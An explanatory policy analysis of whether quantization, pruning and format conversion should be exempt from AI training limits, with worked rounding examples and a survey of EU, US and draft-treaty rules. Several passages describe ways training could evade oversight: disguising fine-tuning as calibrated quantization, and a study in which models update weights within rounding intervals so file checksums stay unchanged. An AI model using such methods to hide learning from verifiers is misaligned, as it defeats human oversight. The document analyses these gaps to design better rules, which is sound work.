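# Exempting quantization, pruning and format conversion from AI training limits, and certifying that capability has not risen

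## Why a rule on training needs an exemption for compression and conversion

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would limit the training of large models, and such a rule has to define training. If training means any change to a model's internal numbers, the rule also covers routine work that shrinks a finished model. One remedy is a safe harbor, a legal provision that treats conduct as compliant if it meets stated conditions. Here, the operation would have to appear on an agreed list, and the resulting model could be no more capable than the original. No known law or treaty draft contains the whole scheme, though most of its parts exist separately.

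Suppose a company has a finished language model with 70 billion weights. Running it ties up expensive chips, so the company wants a copy that is cheaper to run because it stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The company is subject to a rule that forbids changing the weights of large models without a permit. It does not intend to teach the model anything, but almost every number in the new file will differ from the one it replaces. A regulator who only compares the two files cannot tell the copy from a model that someone has trained further.

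### One weight, rounded by hand

Weights are the learned numbers in a neural network that determine what it computes. The network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums to the next layer. Training sets the weights. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, describe it as repeatedly adjusting parameters to minimize a loss function, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. In each round, software runs data forward through the network (the forward pass) and computes the loss. It then works backward (the backward pass) to find the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Inference, which means using the finished model, needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged.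 The backward pass takes twice the computation of the forward pass, so *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) puts the energy used in training at three times that of inference for the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words).

A number format fixes how many bits each weight takes up. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 distinct patterns and four bits allow 16. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at sixteen bits per weight and 35 gigabytes, plus a little overhead, at four. Shrinking the weights can also make the model faster. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimize Weight Rounding via Signed Gradient Descent for the Quantization of LLMs* that the main bottleneck in generating text is often how fast the chip can fetch data from memory.

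Quantization converts numbers to fewer bits, and its simplest method is round-to-nearest. *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (Amboage, Monteagudo-Lago and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a signed 4-bit integer runs from −8 to 7 and a group of weights shares one scale, s. A common rule picks s so that the largest weight in the group maps to the end of that range. If the largest weight is 0.70, then s = 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. A weight of 0.337 divided by s is 3.37, which rounds to 3, and the file stores the 3. At inference the chip multiplies 3 by s and gets 0.30, so the weight has lost 0.037. Any other weight between 0.25 and 0.35 would also become 0.30.

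Pruning removes weights, neurons or whole layers. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that these are usually the ones that contribute little to the output. A weight of 0.004, for example, might become zero. Format conversion may change only the layout of the file, not the weights. A transformation here means any operation of this sort that turns one stored model into another without aiming to teach it anything. The parent model is the one that goes in, and the derivative is the one that comes out.

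### Which of these operations is training?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition of training to test. The paper contains the draft text of an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, including this one. Four of the eight require an authority's approval before training starts, so the definition of training matters beyond this draft.

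Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Their examples include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Round-to-nearest quantization falls outside the rule on training because the software only finds one maximum, divides and rounds, without comparing candidates or using any data. The rule covers fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, by name. It also covers quantization-aware training, because developers train the model while simulating the low-precision format so that the weights adapt to the rounding.

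Much of current practice lies in between. Rounding each weight separately ignores how errors add up, so better methods choose the roundings together. Suppose a second weight in the group is 0.244 and the two weights always receive equal inputs. For an input of 1, they contribute 0.337 + 0.244 = 0.581 in the parent. Round-to-nearest gives 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, an error of 0.081. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the first weight to 0.3 and adds the lost 0.037 to the second before rounding it. The second weight becomes 0.281 and rounds up to 0.3, so the total is 0.6 and the error falls to 0.019. GPTQ needs calibration data, which are sample inputs that engineers run through the model to measure which inputs tend to occur together.

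*The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (2025) states the general problem as finding the grid point v that makes the difference between Xw and Xv as small as possible, where X is a layer's inputs and w its weights. This is a search, though GPTQ does it without gradient descent. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) proves that GPTQ, run in reverse order, gives the same results as Babai's nearest-plane algorithm, a method for finding a nearby point in a lattice. These findings would give a lawyer good grounds to argue that GPTQ falls under "other search/learning methods".

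SignRound, the method of Cheng and colleagues, is even closer to training. It divides each weight by the scale and adds an adjustable offset between −0.5 and 0.5 before rounding. For 200 steps, it runs calibration data forward, compares each quantized block's output with the original block's, runs a backward pass, and adjusts the offsets by gradient descent. In the worked example, the offset can move 3.37 anywhere from 2.87 to 3.87, so with the scale fixed the stored number is 3 or 4 (SignRound also tunes the scale). Taken literally, this is gradient-based optimization of parameters, and a monitor that recognizes training by its backward passes would presumably flag it.

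The argument for leaving GPTQ and SignRound out of the rule is that they are designed to reproduce the parent model's own outputs, so a perfect result would behave exactly like the parent. That is a good argument, but it holds only as long as the target stays the same. SignRound gives each weight little freedom, but 70 billion choices between two neighboring values add up to a great deal of it. An engineer who replaced "match the parent's output" with "give the right answer to these questions" would be fine-tuning with nearly the same code.

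How much the arguable cases matter depends on how far the company wants to compress its model. Cheng and colleagues measured average accuracy on 11 tasks for Mistral-7B, a small open model that scores 63.30 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, with weights in groups of 128, round-to-nearest scored 62.36 and SignRound 62.62. At 2 bits, round-to-nearest fell to 30.52, while SignRound scored 52.71. In this test, an exemption for plain rounding alone would have sacrificed little accuracy at 4 bits but made 2-bit copies nearly useless.

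There is also no ready-made line between training and compression for a rule to use. Afdideh and colleagues sorted 48 ways of modifying a trained model, partly to help regulators, and excluded "low-level mechanical optimizations". That phrase plausibly covers plain rounding, but it is unclear whether it covers SignRound. They also observe that the EU's AI Act gives no technical definition of fine-tuning.

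### Size limits and a stricter alternative

Scher and colleagues' draft restricts training by size, so an operation that falls under the definition is not automatically unlawful. They measure size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of a computation. They use the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher, so low-precision arithmetic does not lower the count. A run above 10²² FLOP, about a week of computation on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, needs prior approval and monitoring. No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. A separate cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which is training a model after its pre-training and includes all training of models that predate the agreement. Scher and colleagues kept the 10²² and 10²⁴ figures in the version they presented at a 2026 conference.

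Most compression uses far less computation than these thresholds. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token and a backward pass about four. If each of SignRound's 200 steps processes eight samples of 2,048 tokens, quantizing a 70-billion-weight model takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one seven-thousandth of the monitoring threshold. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert agency, can lower the thresholds as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues say the computation needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three every year. Even if the thresholds fell at that pace, the monitoring threshold would take eight years to reach SignRound's level. Quantization-aware training uses far more computation. Training the same model on 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which requires approval, and training a parent of 400 billion weights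 takes 2.4 × 10²³, which exceeds the post-training cap.

So this draft poses little risk to the company with the 4-bit copy. The risk grows if regulators decide that counting FLOP is not enough, and they have a reason to. Afdideh and colleagues cite an argument by Hacker and Holweg that a compute threshold may miss techniques such as knowledge editing, which can substantially change a model's behavior with negligible compute. A rule triggered by any change to the weights would close that gap.

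It would also be easy to check. A checksum is a short number computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different number. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model across scattered computers, describes how each machine that runs the model computes a checksum of the weights it has downloaded, compares it with a reference value from the training machines, and discards the file if the two differ. An inspector could make the same comparison without knowing the model's purpose or the company's intentions.

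A test that checks only whether the weights changed cannot distinguish round-to-nearest, SignRound and fine-tuning, because all three change them. A checksum of the whole file would differ even after a format conversion that left every weight intact. The test can also miss learning. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes language models that update their own weights while the quantized file stays the same. Each weight moves only within the interval that rounds to the same stored number. For example, a weight could move from 0.337 to 0.29 while the file still held a 3. The experimenters checked every constrained weight, 1.4 billion of them in the smaller model. In 178 of 184 recorded checks, no stored number had changed. Four of the six exceptions were runs in which the experimenters had deliberately lifted the constraint, and each of the other two involved a single weight.

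Rules that approve models one at a time create a similar difficulty. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise the possibility of chips that run only models approved by an international authority. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says that verification might one day prove, among other things, that the model in service is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations. A 4-bit copy is a different file from the approved model, so without a provision for derivatives, a company would need a new approval for every compressed version it wanted to run.

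### Where an exemption could sit

The definitions in the Scher draft, and its articles on training and chip use, mention neither quantization nor pruning, but several provisions could hold an exemption. The Technical Body may propose changes to technical definitions, so it could propose that listed transformations not count as training runs. That would be too generous, because an operation outside the definition needs no report and no test. The draft also provides for a whitelist of approved AI techniques, which applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP. It limits the methods those runs may use, but the runs still need approval, so a quantization method on the whitelist would still need inspectors' written consent.

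Carve-outs are a better fit for compression and conversion. The Technical Body may grant them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Any member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto a carve-out. A carve-out can allow a run above the 10²⁴ cap under supervision, or give runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ a presumption of approval. The Technical Body could attach conditions to it. The article on chip use already lets verifiers ask operators to declare their workloads, and a company could use that declaration to state which transformation it performed and on which parent model.

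### Why the safe harbor needs two conditions

The list condition requires the operation to be one that the authorities have named in advance, and the capability condition requires the derivative to be no more capable than the parent. A company that meets both has complied. If it fails either, it has not necessarily broken the rule, but it loses the exemption and has to satisfy the general rule, like anyone else who changes a model's weights.

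A list of exempt operations needs a capability condition because the name of an operation can cover more than its intended use. "Quantization with calibration data" describes SignRound as its designers intended it, but it also describes the same code with a different loss function and a set of exam questions as the calibration data. Honest use can also produce higher scores. Cheng and colleagues report an 11-task average of 66.12 for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 at 16 bits and 66.39 for their 4-bit copy. That difference is probably noise, but an average can hide larger changes on individual tests. *SignRoundV2* (2025), which covers a later version of the method, reports one model whose ten-task average went from 67.00 at 16 bits to 66.86 at 4 bits, while its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose by 2.7 points and its score on MMLU, a broad exam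 of academic knowledge, fell by 2.4. Somebody therefore has to examine the derivative itself before certifying that no important capability has risen.

A capability condition without a list of permitted changes would face the same objection that led the agreement's drafters to count FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that limiting capabilities directly would be ideal, but that nobody can know what a model can do until after its training, when it may be too late to contain. It also criticizes existing evaluations, partly for weak elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. If any change to the weights were lawful as long as test scores did not rise, a company could fine-tune as it liked and rely on the testers to miss any gain in capability.

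The list makes the test easier to trust. If a tester knows that the derivative was made from a known parent by plain rounding, they only have to look for accidental gains. If they don't know its history, they have to look for skills that someone trained into the model and then hid, which requires a test that is much harder to design.

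## How existing rules treat compressed and converted models

Lawmakers have rarely had to decide whether compression counts as training. They have more often had to decide whether a modified copy is still the same model, because most legal duties attach to a model and the company responsible for it. Under an inheritance rule, the copy counts as the same model and carries the original's duties. Under a threshold rule, the copy becomes a new model, with duties for whoever modified it, only if the change is large enough. An express exemption lifts a duty that would otherwise apply to a named operation or kind of model. European and American rules contain all three approaches, sometimes in a single document.

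### A provider's own copies in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. Providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also maintain technical documentation. Heavier duties, including continuous risk assessment, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to have. The act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do.

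The Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as part of one model's lifecycle. This includes work that a contractor does on the provider's behalf and work done after the model is on the market. The Commission reasons that developers build a model in repeated, overlapping steps, "such as distillation, quantisation, or merging of model weights", which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. (Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.)

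If the company with the 70-billion-weight model compresses its own product, the Commission does not treat the result as a new model. The company must keep its documentation up to date, and if the original model poses systemic risk, its continuing risk assessment must cover the 4-bit copy. This holds however much compute the company uses. The law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that the compute threshold the Commission uses for outsiders does not apply to original developers.

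Inheritance also does not depend on the copy's quality. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, plain 2-bit rounding roughly halved Mistral-7B's average score. If a provider degraded a systemic-risk model in the same way, the copy would still belong to the parent's lifecycle.

### When another company does the compressing

An outsider who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the Commission adds an indicative criterion that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

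The Commission estimates training compute for large language models of the usual design as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A modification that leaves P unchanged therefore crosses the one-third threshold only if it processes more than a third as many tokens as the original training did. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 1.7 billion weights is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. An outsider would have to train it on more than 12 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. SignRound processes about 3.3 million tokens under the settings assumed earlier, so it would need some 3.7 million times as many.

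Outsiders often do not know how much compute went into the original. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes fixed figures:

- For a parent with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

SignRound uses 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on the 70-billion-weight model. The higher figure is about 2.4 million times that, and the lower one is about 24,000 times that. Round-to-nearest uses even less compute, because it needs only a few operations per weight.

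Quantization-aware training is the only method discussed so far that could plausibly reach a fallback threshold. The earlier example, which used 100 billion tokens and 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, exceeds the lower one. But the fallback applies only to modifiers who cannot estimate the parent's compute, and for small language models it is stricter than the limit of one third of that compute. A modifier who knows that the parent was trained on more than 300 billion tokens can show that the example stays below a third, and the small language models for which the Commission gives token counts were trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion.

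Pruning loosens the Commission's threshold, which is one-third of the compute used to train the original model. An engineer who removes half of a model's weights and then trains the rest to recover lost accuracy uses half as much compute per token. The pruned model could therefore be trained on up to two-thirds as many tokens as the original before the engineer reached the threshold. This appears to be a side effect of using a relative threshold, which the Commission chose in order to treat large and small models equally.

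### A weakness in the one-third test

The Commission expects a modification that uses a third of the original compute to change a model significantly. This is plausible, but it does not follow that a modification that uses less compute leaves the model much the same. Knowledge editing, for example, needs almost no compute. Compression can also change who is able to run a model without adding any capability. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could in principle find a significant change below it. The Commission is less cautious in its *General FAQ*, where it writes that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on the FAQ would check only how much compute it had used. Tests that compare behavior, such as those in the EU's Code of Practice and in work by the Commission's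 Joint Research Centre, would be a more direct way to find significant changes below the threshold.

The rules for counting compute come closer to a safe harbor. The Commission lists examples of computation that a provider need not count toward a model's training total, and compression is not among them. The examples include the recomputation of intermediate values to save memory and "purely diagnostic processes that do not contribute to enhancing model capabilities", such as evaluations. The list thus names specific operations and, for diagnostics, adds a condition about capability. The Commission says the list may change as technology evolves.

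Under the list, a provider who builds a model from existing weights has to include the compute that went into them, so a pruned model presumably carries its parent's total. A provider who distills a model, training a new one to imitate it, does not have to count the parent's training compute. Two small models made from the same large one can therefore have very different reported compute totals.

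The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. They do show how the Commission intends to enforce the act. Its policy page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can impose fines.

The main legislative change of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, seems not to have changed how modified models are treated. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes it as an amending regulation that mostly postpones duties for high-risk systems and narrows some definitions. It also gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models, but it is probably referring to the July 2025 guidelines, since it describes their 10²³ criterion. Newer answers from the Commission's AI Office do discuss modification. According to CADE's *European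 Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, they make responsibility depend on the level of modification and on who has operational control of the resulting system.

### American export controls

The United States included quantization in an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) issued in January 2025. The rule added entry 4E091 to the list of goods and technologies that may require an export license. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covers the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The license requirement applied worldwide, with exceptions for trusted destinations.

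American export law can also apply to goods made abroad with American equipment. The framework extended this principle to models, so weights produced in a foreign data center that uses controlled American chips could need an American license. A note in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) counts foreign-produced weights as controlled even if a developer has since trained them further or altered them, and it names quantization as an example. A 4-bit version therefore does not count as a different item. The National Law Review reads the note in the same way.

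If a company trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in such a data center and then rounds its weights to 4 bits, the smaller file is just as controlled as the original. This is a very strict form of inheritance, since the note has no minimum size of change and no test of capability. A practical drawback is that control depends on the file's training history, which an official cannot determine from the file alone.

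The same rule also set a threshold for fine-tuning. Companies with approved data centers, called validated end users, could not train controlled models in most countries without permission, but they could fine-tune them using up to 25 percent of the original training operations. For a model at the 10²⁶-operation line, this allowed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the total at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The resulting weights were still subject to the rule's limits on storage and transfer.

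The Commerce Department separated permission to perform an operation from the status of the result. A safe harbor for training limits needs to do the same. A regulator could let a company quantize a model without a permit and still apply all of the original model's restrictions to the quantized copy.

The framework also exempts some models. Entry 4E091 excludes open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a further exemption for fine-tuning that uses a limited share of the original training computation, and argues that this exemption covers virtually all derivative models. The department said it left published models alone because their economic and social benefits currently outweighed their risks, but it did not find that the derivatives were harmless.

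In May 2025, Commerce announced in a press release that it would rescind the framework and would not enforce it in the meantime. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Commerce had not taken the steps needed for a formal rescission, so the framework was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect, though unenforced. Pillsbury warns exporters that the statute of limitations is five years. The entry is therefore better evidence of how officials chose to draft a rule than of how one works in practice.

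### State laws and federal measures

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, explicitly defined derivatives of a covered model. They included an unmodified copy, a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, a copy combined with other software, and a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning that exceeded both that amount and a cost of $10 million would have produced a new covered model. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from both the model and its derivatives.

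SB 1047's wording would have avoided a dispute over whether quantization counts as training. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Round-to-nearest quantization uses no data, so it would have been a modification unrelated to fine-tuning. SignRound adjusts weights using calibration data, so a lawyer could have called it fine-tuning. But SignRound uses so little compute that its output would have been a derivative under the bill either way.

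SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, has no comparable list. It covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. The law therefore leaves that decision to the developer. An ordinary 4-bit copy probably would not count as substantially modified, though a developer could decide that it does.

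The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, even if the smaller model used far less than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's counting rules, by contrast, leave the parent model's training out of the smaller model's compute total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law, so the June text is more useful as a drafting example than as a guide to the law in force.

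Federal measures from 2026 add little guidance on derivative models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). An order that names specific models is quick to write, but officials then have to decide whether a compressed copy counts as the named model.

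*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill to ban superintelligence, defines the banned systems to include any that "can easily be modified to exhibit" capabilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. The summary has no separate definition of a derivative, but this wording would cover some compressed models. If a company pruned a banned system until it fell below that threshold, and a little retraining could restore what it had lost, the pruned copy would remain banned. No test of the copy in its current state can settle whether it could easily be modified in this way. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development", and the summary leaves open whether that includes compression.

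### Permitting a method while restricting research into better ones

Limits on research, as well as limits on training, might affect compression. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a companion website with a draft treaty on superintelligence. Article VIII of the treaty restricts research, including improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would improve "model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use".

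The article restricts research into better methods, not the use of existing ones. A company could keep using GPTQ as published, unless another article forbade it, but a team looking for a more accurate successor might need the treaty agency's approval. At 2 bits, the 70-billion-weight model would take up about 18 gigabytes, half as much as at 4 bits. A method that made the 2-bit version nearly as accurate as the original would let the same chips serve more copies of it, making deployment and use more efficient.

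The category covers methods "used to create frontier models", which could be read to exclude quantization because it begins only once the model exists. But that reading would give the words "deployment" and "use" little effect, since both also come after creation. A separate category covers training methods optimized for consumer hardware, and would probably include new ways of fine-tuning compressed models on a home computer.

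The treaty agency's Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Controlled research could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to prevent Banned research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. The division could also answer researchers' questions about these boundaries and change them. A company adapting SignRound to an unfamiliar kind of network might need to ask the division, because it is not obvious when adjusting a known method becomes improving it.

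A safe harbor's list of permitted operations therefore could not grow through ordinary research and publication. If the division banned work on better quantizers, the list would stay roughly as it was when the treaty took effect. If it allowed such work as Controlled research, the agency would see each new method before industry did and could assess it for the list at the same time.

### Who has to prove what

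The main advantage of inheritance is that nobody can escape a duty by re-encoding a file. The regulator has to prove only where the copy came from, not what it can do. A company that thinks its copy has become too weak to matter has to make that case itself. The EU already handles classification this way. A provider may argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP lacks the capabilities that the AI Act presumes, but the Commission puts the burden of evidence on the provider, expects arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and keeps the duties in force while it considers them.

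Even if a compressed or converted copy counts as "the same model" and inherits the original's duties, the company may not have been allowed to make it. A rule that forbids changing the weights without a permit applies to the act of changing them, so a company that had none is in breach however the copy is classified.

The one-third criterion lets almost everyone who quantizes an open model, mostly hobbyists and small firms, ignore the provider's duties after one rough calculation. Below the threshold, the regulator would have to show that a modification that used little compute had changed the model significantly, probably without having received any report about it. By contrast, someone other than the original provider who crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on the full set of duties, and the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities.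 For other general-purpose models, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

This allocation suits a law about documentation and risk management, where the original provider is still responsible for the parent model. It suits a cap on training less well. The cap is meant to prevent capability gains, and a regulator who hears only about modifications that use a lot of compute will miss those that raise capability with little.

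An express exemption can put the burden on the company earlier. Lawyers generally expect whoever relies on an exception to show that it applies, so a company claiming the safe harbor would have to identify the parent model, name the operation and produce evidence that capability had not risen. This is more work than a threshold requires and would be excessive for a hobbyist with a small model, but it is easier to justify for the few companies whose models are large enough to fall under a training cap. Those companies have the parent's weights and the records of the operation, while a regulator who had to prove a violation would start with neither.

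## Choosing which operations to list

It is safer to sort operations by what an expert can prove about the derivative than by engineers' names for them. "Format conversion", "pruning" and even "lossless" each cover some operations that leave a model's behavior unchanged and others that change it. After an exact transformation, the derivative computes the same function as the parent on every permitted input, so proving this satisfies the capability condition. An approximate transformation changes some outputs, usually slightly, and an expert can prove at most how far the weights moved or what information went into moving them.

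### The Joint Research Centre's list

The closest thing to a ready-made list comes from a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, discuss how to measure whether a modified model behaves differently enough to count as a new one. The views are the authors' own, not the Commission's. They name three changes that cannot make a model's behavior substantially different:

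- changing the format in which a computer stores the model
- changing the chips, if the output stays the same
- changing the algorithms that compute the output, if the results are identical

They put fine-tuning, unlearning (making a model forget something), pruning and quantization on the other side. All four affect behavior and performance. They expect unlearning, pruning and quantization to degrade performance in most cases, and they observe that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. This supports treating compression more leniently than fine-tuning, although a general tendency does not prove anything about a particular derivative.

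The list needs some changes before a regulator could use it. The entries on chips and algorithms require unchanged results, but the entry on storage formats does not, and some format changes alter the numbers. The entry for quantization is too broad. In a table of ways to measure each alteration, Pacchiardi and colleagues mark cost, computation and data as not applicable to quantization. That is roughly right for round-to-nearest but wrong for GPTQ and SignRound, which use calibration data.

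### Files that decode to the same weights

The easiest operations to list are those that anybody can undo. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) presents DFloat11, a file format that shrinks a language model by about 30 percent and restores every bit of the original weights when the model runs. It removes waste in BF16, the 16-bit number format that most recent language models use. BF16 uses one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the power of two that sets a number's rough size) and seven for the fraction, which sets the value more precisely.

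Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but Zhang and colleagues found only about 40 in the weights they examined, and a few of those were much more common than the rest. *ZipServ* (2026), which describes a similar system, reports that the seven most common exponents cover more than 95 percent of weights. DFloat11 gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes. An exponent then takes about 2.6 bits on average, and a whole weight about 11 instead of 16. The chip decodes the weights one block of the network at a time, uses them, and discards the decoded weights.

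An inspector can prove that such a file is exact by decoding it and comparing the result with the parent. A checksum of the decoded weights, taken in a fixed order, will match one taken from the parent's weights, even though the compressed file's own checksum differs. An exact file can still be easier to deploy than its parent. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 shrinks from 812 to 551 gigabytes and fits on one eight-chip server, where the original needed two.

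Some compressed files can be restored only with additional data. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) includes a method that stores the difference between two successive snapshots of a model. Restoring one snapshot from that file requires the other, so the company would have to declare both the file and the other snapshot.

Repackaging needs two more conditions. The settings that travel with the weights, such as the vocabulary that splits text into tokens, must stay the same because they also affect the model's behavior. The new file should also contain only data. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that in 2024 researchers found hidden code in roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The code ran on any machine that loaded the models.

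Cesarano and Monperrus also observe that format conversion and serialization (packing a model into a file) typically produce identical outputs from identical inputs. This helps an inspector who wants to repeat the operation, but it does not show that the derivative behaves like the parent. Round-to-nearest quantization, for example, is just as repeatable but changes almost every weight.

### Converting between number formats

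"Format conversion" can also mean moving the weights from one number format to another, and then the direction matters. Here is what three common formats do to the 0.337 from the earlier example:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | 0.337 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.3370000 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.3378906 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.3369141 |

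Converting weights from BF16 to FP32 is exact, because it only appends sixteen zeros to the fraction. Converting from FP32 to BF16 is a mild form of quantization, even if the company calls it format conversion, because it removes sixteen bits and can change a weight by up to about 0.4 percent.

Converting BF16 to FP16 is a less obvious case, since both formats use 16 bits. FP16 has the longer fraction, so a BF16 weight of 0.3378906 carries over unchanged. But FP16 has a much smaller range, and a value above 65,504 becomes infinite. Small BF16 weights convert exactly down to about 0.0000076, below which FP16 starts to round them and eventually turns them into zero. A program can check in one pass whether every weight falls within the safe range, so an inspector can establish for any model whether this conversion preserved the weights.

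The check covers only the stored weights, though, and a company that converts a model to FP16 usually wants the chip to calculate in FP16 as well. The values that pass between layers, called activations, can then overflow even if every weight is small. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, found that this happens in Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, at every size from 1 to 27 billion weights. By contrast, *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) reports maximum values between 120 and 1,733 for five forecasting models, at least 38 times below the FP16 limit. Those figures come from 52 dates in 2024, so they are strong evidence about ordinary weather but don't prove that no input could cause an overflow.

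Low-precision arithmetic can make a model worse even without overflow. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a small language model whose scores for possible next tokens share a large offset, with a median of 1,061, while the top two scores typically differ by 0.73. BF16 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so rounding erases the ranking. The model's loss rose from 4.55 to 6.68 when both the weights and the arithmetic were in BF16, but only to 4.56 with BF16 weights and FP32 arithmetic. A declaration that said only "converted to BF16" would omit the precision of the arithmetic, which accounted for nearly all of the increase.

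Higher precision doesn't guarantee a better score either. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports results for a small reasoning model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, the model scored 30.94 in FP16, 29.90 in BF16 and 28.44 in FP32. These gaps may well be noise, but a certifier who treated any rise in score as disqualifying would reject a conversion from FP32 to either of the other formats.

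### Rearranging a network without changing its function

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the matching weights in the next layer, makes the network compute the same sum in a different order. In exact arithmetic the output doesn't change, and anyone who knows the new order can undo the swap.

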